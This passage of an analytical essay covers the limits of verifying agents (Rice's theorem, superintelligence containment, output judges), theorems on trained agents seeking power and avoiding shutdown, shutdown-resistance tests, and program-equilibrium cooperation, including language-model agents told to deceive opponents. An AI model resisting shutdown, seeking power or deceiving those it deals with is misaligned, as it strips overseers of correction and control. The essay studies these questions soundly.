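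An observer who watches the whole approach can tell these two designs apart, but could not tell either of them from a vehicle with a small computer that looked up the right wheel speeds in a table. The builder of any of these machines can deduce its movements with a line of arithmetic, while an observer has to choose among all the mechanisms that would fit those movements. Deduction is this easy only because the machines are so small. For larger programs it can be as hard as inferring a mechanism from behaviour, and there are mathematical limits to what can be deduced about programs in general.

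### What Rice's theorem rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In the 1950s Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what a program does with its inputs, such as whether it ever outputs the word "defect". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

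Rice's theorem does not prevent proofs about a particular agent. Always Defect's one-line rule is enough to prove that it will defect in every round. The theorem also allows procedures that work on a restricted class of programs. If a programming language has no way to repeat an instruction, every program written in it stops, so a halting checker for that language can answer yes every time. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, or to what a program does in its first thousand steps on a given input, which anyone can discover by running it that far.

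Rice's theorem also implies that any reliable system of proof leaves some programs undecided, with no proof that they have a certain behavioural property and no proof that they lack it. If the system decided every program, a computer could go through all possible proofs in order of length until it reached the right one, and this would be the general procedure that Rice showed to be impossible. This gives no reason to expect that an agent designed with proof in mind will be among the undecided programs. Agents that try to predict each other by reading each other's programs face a related risk of endless regress, which some of them can avoid with the help of Löb's theorem, a result about what a system of proof can establish about itself.

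Real agents have finite memory. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* states. If the agent uses no randomness and nothing around it changes, it must return to an earlier state within 2^*M* steps and then repeat itself forever. In principle, one could therefore answer any question about its future by running it until a state recurs. But 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters of text, allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof is useful here because it can cover all the states without listing them.

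A general procedure for finite agents would also have to work for every size of memory. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims to prove that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. He relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem for unlimited inputs. His argument for the class of all finite hardware uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Such a result concerns the whole class, and each machine of a fixed size remains decidable in principle, though the number of states makes this difficult.

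### When there is no shortcut

Some runs are unnecessary because a formula gives the answer. Tit for Tat scores *n* − 1 in *n* rounds against Always Defect, so we can calculate its score after a million rounds without playing them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after *n* steps with much less work than carrying out the *n* steps. Rule 110, the row of cells that can perform any computation, is a natural candidate. A very powerful shortcut that worked from every starting row would speed up every computation encoded in the cells, and computer scientists have proved that some computations cannot be sped up that far.

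Irreducibility differs from undecidability. The state of Rule 110 after a million steps is decidable, because a computer can carry out the steps. Undecidability arises with questions that set no time limit, such as whether a certain pattern will ever appear.

In Bedau's account, a large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation. Often a large-scale state can be derived without simulation even when the details can't. Suppose Always Defect plays an iterated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that chooses each move by running Rule 110 and reading one of the cells. Working out the exact score might require the whole run, but we know in advance that Always Defect will not finish behind. A claim that an agent's behaviour "can be found only by running it" therefore needs to specify a level of abstraction, meaning the set of variables used to describe the system.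 The sequence of moves and the order of finish are two such levels, and here only the first may need a simulation.

### Whether a superintelligence can be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) also use undecidability in an argument about AI safety. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal version in 2021, they conclude that limits inherent in computing would keep people from preventing a machine far more intelligent than themselves from doing harm.

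They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a checker that takes a program and its input and reports whether running the program would harm people. Suppose a checker always answered correctly. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when *T* stops, so the checker's answer would tell us whether *T* stops. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no checker can always answer correctly.

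The proof is sound, but like Rice's it concerns a checker for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to simulate any other program. But a machine with that ability need not run every program it comes across. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and its owner may still be able to prove that the calculator on it is harmless. The argument does apply to a machine that would carry out any program it found in its input, because no procedure could sort all the possible inputs into safe and dangerous ones.

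The argument also requires a checker that never allows a harmful action and never blocks a harmless one. The halting problem does not rule out a cautious checker that blocks every action it cannot prove safe, sometimes including harmless ones. Formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program meets a specification, works on this principle. Alfonseca and colleagues reject it for superintelligence. They argue that it suits only highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas people would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and its input would be the state of the world. This is a serious practical objection, but it is based on the limits of existing techniques and not on the theorem.

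The busy beaver, an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues in 2016, now illustrates how much people can prove about a restricted class of programs. A busy beaver is a Turing machine, a very simple kind of program. Of all the machines with the same number of internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, it leaves the most marks. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. For five states, Alfonseca and colleagues could cite only a record holder, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 machines that nobody had classified. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine runs longer than the record holder and then stops. Its members combined methods that covered many machines at once with separate proofs for the hardest ones.

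Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can check every AI system for alignment, meaning that it does what its makers intend. They conclude that builders should construct agents they can verify instead of checking arbitrary ones afterwards. A builder would start with a few operations known to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, ordinary neural networks always finish computing, because they have a finite number of layers and each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. A language model that writes until it produces a stop signal isn't guaranteed to finish, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs a further limit, such as a cap on the number of steps in the loop.

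Once a model is certain to halt, its builder can add a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output, and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. Every output then satisfies the judge, even if nobody understands the model. Melo and colleagues, whose argument appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, concede that a guarantee of halting does not make an agent aligned, that checking it may still be intractable and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. They also admit that the same construction could produce a provably misaligned system. For an agent that acts in the world, the judge would have to predict the consequences of each action, and the agent can do a lot of damage before it halts. So agents with provable limits are possible, contrary to what Alfonseca and colleagues' title suggests. It is still unknown whether anyone can build one that has the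 right limits and is also useful for the problems they list.

### Agents that learn their policies

The builder of a Braitenberg vehicle chooses its wiring. In reinforcement learning, where an agent practises for rewards, the policy depends on the random numbers with which training starts, the situations the agent meets and when the builder stops training, as well as on the code and the reward. If all of these are held constant, the policy is settled, but the only way to discover it is to run the training.

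*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and in a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent whose goal is to collect keys and one whose goal is to open chests may earn the same reward in training, so the reward cannot determine which of the two training produces, and no one could have found out by reading the code.

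### The power-seeking theorem

One way to generalise about trained agents is to start from their environment. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for it informally. A machine that is switched off cannot fetch coffee or prove theorems, so almost any goal seems to give a machine a reason to stay on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the hypothesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

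Turner and colleagues describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite number of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They keep the states and actions fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

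Suppose an agent can go left to a single end state or right to a junction from which it can reach three others. It stays permanently in the end state it enters, and its only goal is to maximise its long-run average reward. If the rewards of the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. If the state on the left represents shutdown and there are 99 end states on the right, avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 99/100.

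Turner and colleagues avoid assuming independent draws by taking any reward function and considering every way of redistributing its rewards among the states. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be arranged in 24 ways, 18 of which put the 4 on the right. The proof pairs arrangements. Whenever going left is better, swapping the reward of the left-hand state with that of one particular state on the right makes going right better. Each arrangement that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as left. This is what "most" means in the theorem, and it is a weaker claim than the figure of 3/4. With rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −1, going right is strictly better in only 6 arrangements, and in the other 18 both directions are equally good. The same pairing works in larger environments if the two sets of long-run outcomes do not overlap and exchanging the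 labels of states can turn the smaller set into part of the larger one.

The power of a state *s* also has an exact definition in the model:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. If each state's reward is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, the end state on the left has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction on the right has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

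In Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost enters a "game over" state and can never leave it, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Turner and colleagues infer that avoiding immediate death is optimal in the long run for most reward functions, even though most of those functions do not resemble the game's usual score. They conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, but they only conjecture that such policies would also accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

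### What the count depends on

The theorem supports one form of instrumental convergence without assuming that machines have human instincts. But it relies on counting reward functions, and the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad shows this with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with four end states, dividing the left-hand one into nine gives twelve end states and lowers the probability that going right is optimal from 3/4 to 1/4.

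Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem a choice. If they accept the result, builders could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland alike, they can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state. The reply seems right to me about the probability, which returns to 3/4 because nine states that always share one reward count as one. But then the conclusion depends on which differences between outcomes matter to the agent, and we can't learn that from the map of the environment or the theorem.

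Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a different argument to reach a more favourable conclusion. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are random, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to receive a given utility. This agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the second does, and more. Survival is roughly such an option, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened without it.

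Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking of options by power can predict what a random agent will probably do. His proof uses a choice with four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the others, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on whether agents are mostly easy or hard to please. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence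 predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since almost any goal would benefit from such power. He does not argue that the goals of real agents will be anything like random.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues say that their results cover only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal, even when they are better than any human's. They still expected the main conclusions to generalise. Optimality matters less than it seems, because in the example with four end states, an agent that always sought the lowest reward would also go right with probability 3/4, and so would one that chose among the end states at random. The agent's choice only has to depend on the rewards rather than on which state carries them.

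Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, develop this idea by replacing optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect the agent from one outcome to others. They show that many ways of making decisions are retargetable, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. But changing the reward function does not redirect a policy that has already finished training. If an agent has learned to go left and no longer receives rewards, it will still go left after the change. For a trained policy, the relevant question is what other training would have produced, and how likely that training was.

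In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training rewards and now faces a choice about shutdown in a situation it never met in training. If a compatible goal favours shutdown, another can be made by swapping the values it gives to shutdown and to some state the agent could visit repeatedly. The new goal fits the training just as well, because neither state came up there. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, it now favours staying on, since it can collect the larger reward many times. Goals that avoid shutdown are therefore common among those that fit the training. To conclude that the agent will probably have such a goal, one must also assume that it pursues a goal at all and that training does not strongly favour goals that accept shutdown.

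Thorstad's main objection is to assumptions of this second kind. Mathematically, someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could have had these values reversed. This does not mean that the person was lucky to turn out kind, and listing more crimes he might have committed does not make him more likely to be a criminal. Thorstad argues that, similarly, an agent that has learned from reasonably good data may be very unlikely to acquire most of the values that permutation produces. The analogy does not establish that training is so reliable. Part of his support is that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked it to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, but this is better evidence of how the model answers than of how it would act. His objection does show that counting the possible reward functions cannot replace knowing how training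 selects among them.

He also distinguishes three claims that are easily confused: power may be useful for many goals, many agents may pursue it, and they may pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their aims, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. The theorem concerns what is optimal for a given reward function, so it bears most directly on the first claim. If an agent's reward gave enough weight to human control, letting people switch it off would be optimal.

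*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Reward changes an agent's policy during training, but the resulting agent may aim at something else or at nothing in particular. *The Veto Variable* therefore treats whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable as an open empirical question. Researchers can study an agent's behaviour, if not its internal representations, by placing it in situations where it could resist shutdown. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, these tests estimate how often a particular agent resists under particular instructions. An agent that never resisted in a hundred runs could still have a small probability of doing so.

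## Agents that predict each other by reading each other's programs

An agent with access to another agent's program can work out how that agent will behave, just as a researcher can. This matters for the philosopher David Gauthier's claim, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with those who will cooperate in return. Gauthier called agents with this disposition constrained maximisers. Straightforward maximisers do whatever best serves their own interests at each moment. In a single prisoner's dilemma with the pay-offs given earlier, two straightforward maximisers defect and get 1 point each, while two constrained maximisers who recognise each other cooperate and get 3 each.

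Gauthier argued that if an agent does best by having a disposition, then it is rational to act on it, even when defecting would earn 5 points instead of 3. This reverses the usual view, that a disposition is rational only if the acts it leads to are rational. Critics object that Gauthier changes what "rational" means. A tournament can test whether agents with the disposition do better than others, but it can't settle that dispute.

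The answer depends on whether the agents can recognise each other. Gauthier called agents "transparent" if others can see their intentions completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but that we predict each other often enough to count as "translucent". Programs can come much closer to transparency, because one program can read or run another.

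### Danielson's players

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) built "moral robots" and entered them in tournaments against amoral ones. He wanted to justify morality without moral premises, so he judged players only by how well they served their own interests. Each pair played just once, because in a repeated game an agent may cooperate only to avoid retaliation.

According to Wiegel's thesis, Danielson divided the difficulty into two problems. An agent has an assurance problem if it cannot make its promise to cooperate credible, and a prediction problem if it cannot tell which opponents are worth the risk of cooperating with. The players were decision functions in Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer deduces the answers to queries from them. An unconditional cooperator needs only two lines. One makes it cooperate when it moves first, and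 the other makes it cooperate when it moves second, whatever the opponent has done.

In the sequential version of the game, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In David Hume's example, two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer whose corn ripens first will have no reason to return the favour. His neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone.

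Danielson's conditional cooperator escapes the farmers' predicament by running its opponent's program. When it moves first, it runs the program to find out how the opponent would respond to cooperation, and cooperates only if the opponent would too. When it moves second, it already knows the opponent's move and can make the same move without running the program. Danielson also let each player decide whether other players could inspect its decision function.

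Wiegel reports that the conditional cooperator got the highest total score. It avoids exploitation by unconditional defectors and still gains from cooperating with everyone else. But it cannot come first in every population. With the pay-offs used here, a conditional cooperator that meets one unconditional cooperator, one unconditional defector and one of its own kind gets 7 points (3 + 1 + 3). An unconditional defector that meets the same three opponents also gets 7 (5 + 1 + 1). In a large population paired at random, defectors do better than conditional cooperators whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. Wiegel lists the make-up of the population among the assumptions that may have favoured particular strategies.

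### A loop between conditional cooperators

In the simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's move. The conditional cooperator can still run an unconditional defector's program, get the answer "defect" and defect in return. But when it meets another conditional cooperator, it runs the opponent's program, which runs its own, which runs the opponent's again, and no call ever returns an answer. So it fails against the opponents it most needs to cooperate with. The two versions of the game are similar enough that someone might not analyze them separately, and Danielson discovered the difference when his program got stuck.

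This is procedural impossibility, but only for one way of carrying out Gauthier's idea. The idea itself doesn't always determine what the agents will do. If each of two agents will do whatever the other does, their dispositions allow them both to cooperate or both to defect. If one agent copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves fits both dispositions. A programmer therefore has to add a way of selecting an outcome to the theory.

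Danielson repaired the conditional cooperator by having it examine the opponent's decision function instead of running it. The scores then matched those of the sequential game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the repaired program an approximation to constrained maximisation. It cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and it defects against unconditional defectors, but it still cannot play coherently with some programs.

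### A moral monster

Danielson then found a weakness in Gauthier's disposition. A conditional cooperator gets 3 points from an unconditional cooperator when it could safely have taken 5. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate in return for cooperation and would defect otherwise. These are the points that each player in the left-hand column gets from a single game:

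| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the conditional cooperator against all four, and better against the unconditional cooperator. By Gauthier's test, it therefore has the more rational disposition wherever there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps 1994) illustrates the difference with two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the customer bargains.

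According to Philipps, Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson answered with an evolutionary argument. Conditional cooperators support unconditional ones, and so indirectly support the defectors who exploit them. Reciprocal cooperators drive out the unconditional cooperators, which leaves the defectors without anyone to exploit. The table shows that conditional and unconditional cooperators score the same in a population without defectors, so the unconditional ones can become the majority, and then defectors can thrive. But a reciprocal cooperator always outscores a defector in a randomly paired population, because it does better against conditional and reciprocal cooperators and equally well against the others.

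Philipps objects to the moral reasoning. He compares it, using an example from Gauthier, to killing all the rabbits in a field so that the foxes starve. Applied to people, the same reasoning recommends getting rid of the careless so that swindlers have nobody to cheat. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defends a later program that also exploits unconditional cooperators. In its example, someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, and the pay-offs can be set up so that the virus counts as an unconditional cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody thinks the patient owes it to the virus to spread it. The example shows that exploiting an unconditional cooperator can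 be innocent, but here it is innocent because a virus, unlike a trusting customer, has no claims on us. The pay-off table does not distinguish between the two, so Danielson's experiment can show that the reciprocal cooperator scores well, but not that it is moral.

### Comparing source code

In the 1980s the economists R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that avoids the loop by comparing its opponent's text with its own instead of running the opponent. It cooperates if the texts are identical and defects if they are not. The program doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, because it can reconstruct its own text from a shorter description, a technique called quining.

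Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such programs in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and chooses a move. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could expect to do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same. Two copies of the text-comparing program meet this condition. Each player gets 3 points, and a player who submitted any other program would get at most 1, because the remaining copy would defect.

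Defection is still the better move whatever the other player does, but the players now choose programs, and one player's choice can change what the other's program does. This makes cooperation stable in a game played only once. Mutual defection is also stable, because if both players submit Always Defect, neither can gain by switching. Some equilibria are lopsided. Suppose Row's program cooperates only when it reads one particular text from Column, and Column's program cooperates half the time when it reads Row's text and never otherwise. Row then averages 1.5 points and Column averages 4. Row can't do better by switching, because Column's program would defect against any other program, leaving Row with at most 1.

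The text-comparing program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that it would defect against a copy that differed only by an irrelevant comment. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would then have to decide in advance which opponents deserved cooperation, a decision Gauthier's agents were supposed to make for themselves.

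### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs because a program's text can be coded as a number. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

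It is hard to see how the search could succeed when two FairBots meet, since each one's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their design. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that they cooperate. The theorem covers any sentence φ for which PA can prove "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true". It says that PA can then also prove φ itself. The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev discovered, is short:

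1. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If PA contained a proof of φ, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so φ would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's text, so PA can prove it. In symbols, PA proves □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ has a proof in PA.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
5. FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both copies cooperate.

The result depends on which action the program has to prove. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the five steps shows that two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule seems more generous than FairBot's.

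FairBots do not have to be identical, or even written in the same programming language, to cooperate with each other. Let *A* be the sentence that one FairBot cooperates with a second, and *B* the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. PA therefore also proves that if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then *A* and *B* are both true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves both *A* and *B*.

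The FairBot in the theorem searches an infinite set of proofs, so a real program would have to stop at some maximum proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have now used a computer to check the argument for this kind of cooperation. But Barasz and colleagues concede that the computations might be intractably long.

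FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's conditional cooperator did. PrudentBot, the program behind the virus example, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. To prove this about FairBot, it must rule out that PA proves the false statement that the defector cooperates. PA alone cannot rule this out, because Gödel showed that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent for this proof. It then cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

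### Simulation with a way out

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the method that had trapped Danielson's program in a loop. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own text as input and copies the result.

When two such programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, but each call has a probability ε of ending the chain. The probability that the chain continues beyond *n* calls is (1 − ε)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If *E* is the average number of calls, then *E* = 1 + (1 − ε)*E*, because there is always one call, and with probability 1 − ε it is followed by another chain with the same average length. Therefore *E* = 1/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 calls, and only about 0.6 per cent of chains exceed 100. The last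 call returns "cooperate" and every earlier call copies it, so both programs always cooperate and get 3 points each.

An unconditional defector benefits only in the rare cases when Oesterheld's program cooperates without checking its opponent. With ε at 0.05, the defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating. The program gets 0.95, slightly less than the 1 point FairBot would get. Occasional defection also lowers an opponent's score. For each percentage point by which an opponent raises its chance of defecting, it gains about 0.02 points from its own defections but loses about 0.0285 because the program copies 95 per cent of them. With these pay-offs, two copies of the program are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

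Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat. The outright cooperation corresponds to Tit for Tat's first move, and each simulation corresponds to a previous round. This lets him turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for games played once. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the program also forms a cooperative equilibrium with a FairBot that uses proofs instead of simulation. Even a program that always ran its opponent, like Danielson's first version, would finish running against Oesterheld's program, because the chain of simulations ends if either program can act without simulating the other.

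Simulation demands less than proof, since an agent can run a program that nobody understands. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the outputs of large neural networks. But simulation can be slow, a drawback mentioned in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that gives the program in a few lines of Python. The problem is worse with three players. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others. Each call that doesn't cooperate outright then starts two more, and with ε at 0.05 and independent random draws, the process has only about a 1 in 19 chance of ever ending.

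### Language models as programmers

Theorists wrote all these programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could read and write programs for such games.

The SPARC reading test uses 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. To stop models from relying on names such as "Tit for Tat", the researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names. In the hardest version, they also replaced the other names in the code with meaningless strings. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best performer, correctly predicted 88 per cent of the strategies with disguised names and 84.2 per cent in the hardest version. Asking a model to reason step by step often made a large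 difference; for example, it raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. The models made more mistakes about strategies that use random numbers.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent that can recognise a conditional cooperator could decide to reciprocate. SPARC does not quite test this ability. Tit for Tat and an unconditional cooperator get the same label because both cooperate for ten rounds when paired with an unconditional cooperator. A reciprocal cooperator needs to tell them apart, and even a conditional cooperator needs to know how its opponent would treat it, rather than how the opponent would treat another agent.

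In the writing experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds on their behalf. Each program received the other's code as input. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's code and wrote new programs, continuing for ten meta-rounds. The experiment included ten runs for each pairing of three kinds of instruction. One told the agent to maximise its pay-off, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and the third to use deception where it helped.

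The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coloured coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 if its opponent takes a coin of that colour. All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative agents, which their opponents moderately exploited. Agents instructed to be deceptive tried to exploit their opponents most often, according to a judge based on GPT-4o, but did not substantially outscore them.

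The programs used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round. After that, the agents mainly revised their own programs between meta-rounds instead of having them inspect the opponent's code during play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code. The experiment therefore shows that language models can write programs that cooperate, but it gives little evidence about whether visible code made them cooperate. A single-round game, with the code visible in some runs and hidden in others, would be a better test of Gauthier's claim.

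Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also put the average pay-offs into a standard equation for evolution, in which a type of agent becomes more common if it scores above the population's average. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their pay-offs took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, there were stable populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive ones. Visible code therefore did not lead to a single, cooperative outcome, but the calculation used three fixed types and did not cover agents that keep inventing new programs. An earlier study by Adrian Hutter, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, found that transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not converge on cooperation.

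### How transparent agents would have to be

The proofs and programs show that self-interested agents can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's program and respond to it. They don't show this for opaque agents. If neither program can take account of the other, a player's choice of program cannot affect the opponent's move, and defecting earns more whatever the opponent does. They also don't show that transparent agents will choose the cooperative equilibrium over mutual defection or an unequal bargain. Barasz and colleagues point out that no program is the best choice against every opponent, because for any program someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in such games.

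Real agents are never fully transparent, but Gauthier's defenders can reply that translucency may be enough, and a calculation with the pay-offs used here supports them. Suppose a population contains only conditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, and each conditional cooperator correctly identifies an opponent's type with the same probability, independently of what the opponent does. If the conditional cooperators are right 88 per cent of the time, they outscore the defectors once they make up more than about 8 per cent of the population. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, they need to make up more than about 42 per cent. Below about 63 per cent accuracy, they score lower than the defectors whatever their share of the population.

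The calculation assumes that defectors don't disguise themselves. They have a strong incentive to do so, because a defector gets 5 points instead of 1 from every conditional cooperator it fools. The strategies in SPARC's library were not written to mislead a reader, so accuracy on them may not carry over to deceptive code. An agent could cooperate only with programs simple enough to check, but it would then miss out on cooperating with honest opponents whose programs are complicated.

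Kovarik (2024) notes that it is generally easy to run several copies of an AI agent, erase its memory or inspect its source code. But people can have a neural network's complete code and still be unable to predict what it will do. Running a copy avoids this problem only if the copy receives the same instructions, memories and information as the original. An opaque agent can also submit a short program to play for it, as the language models did. The opponent then needs to understand only the program, but the program doesn't show what the agent will do outside the game.

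Being able to read an agent's program helps only if the agent will run that program. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their model. In Danielson's tournament, the computer executed the players' programs as written, so no player could display one program and run another, or change its decision after its opponent had committed itself. Danielson, like Gauthier, wanted agents to keep their agreements because of their own dispositions and not because an institution compelled them. Outside a tournament, someone would have to guarantee that each agent runs the program it shows. The guarantor would not have to punish defection, but the agents would still rely on an institution to make their promises credible.

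## Testing in many runs whether commitment to a plan pays

Agents can also commit to plans without promising anyone anything. Michael Bratman, the philosopher whose belief-desire-intention model Wiegel used for his voters, argues that such commitment helps agents who have limited time to think. Someone who has decided to attend an afternoon meeting can stop asking whether to go and start working out how to get there. She can also ignore any invitation that would keep her away. She will sometimes miss something better, but she saves the time of weighing every alternative.

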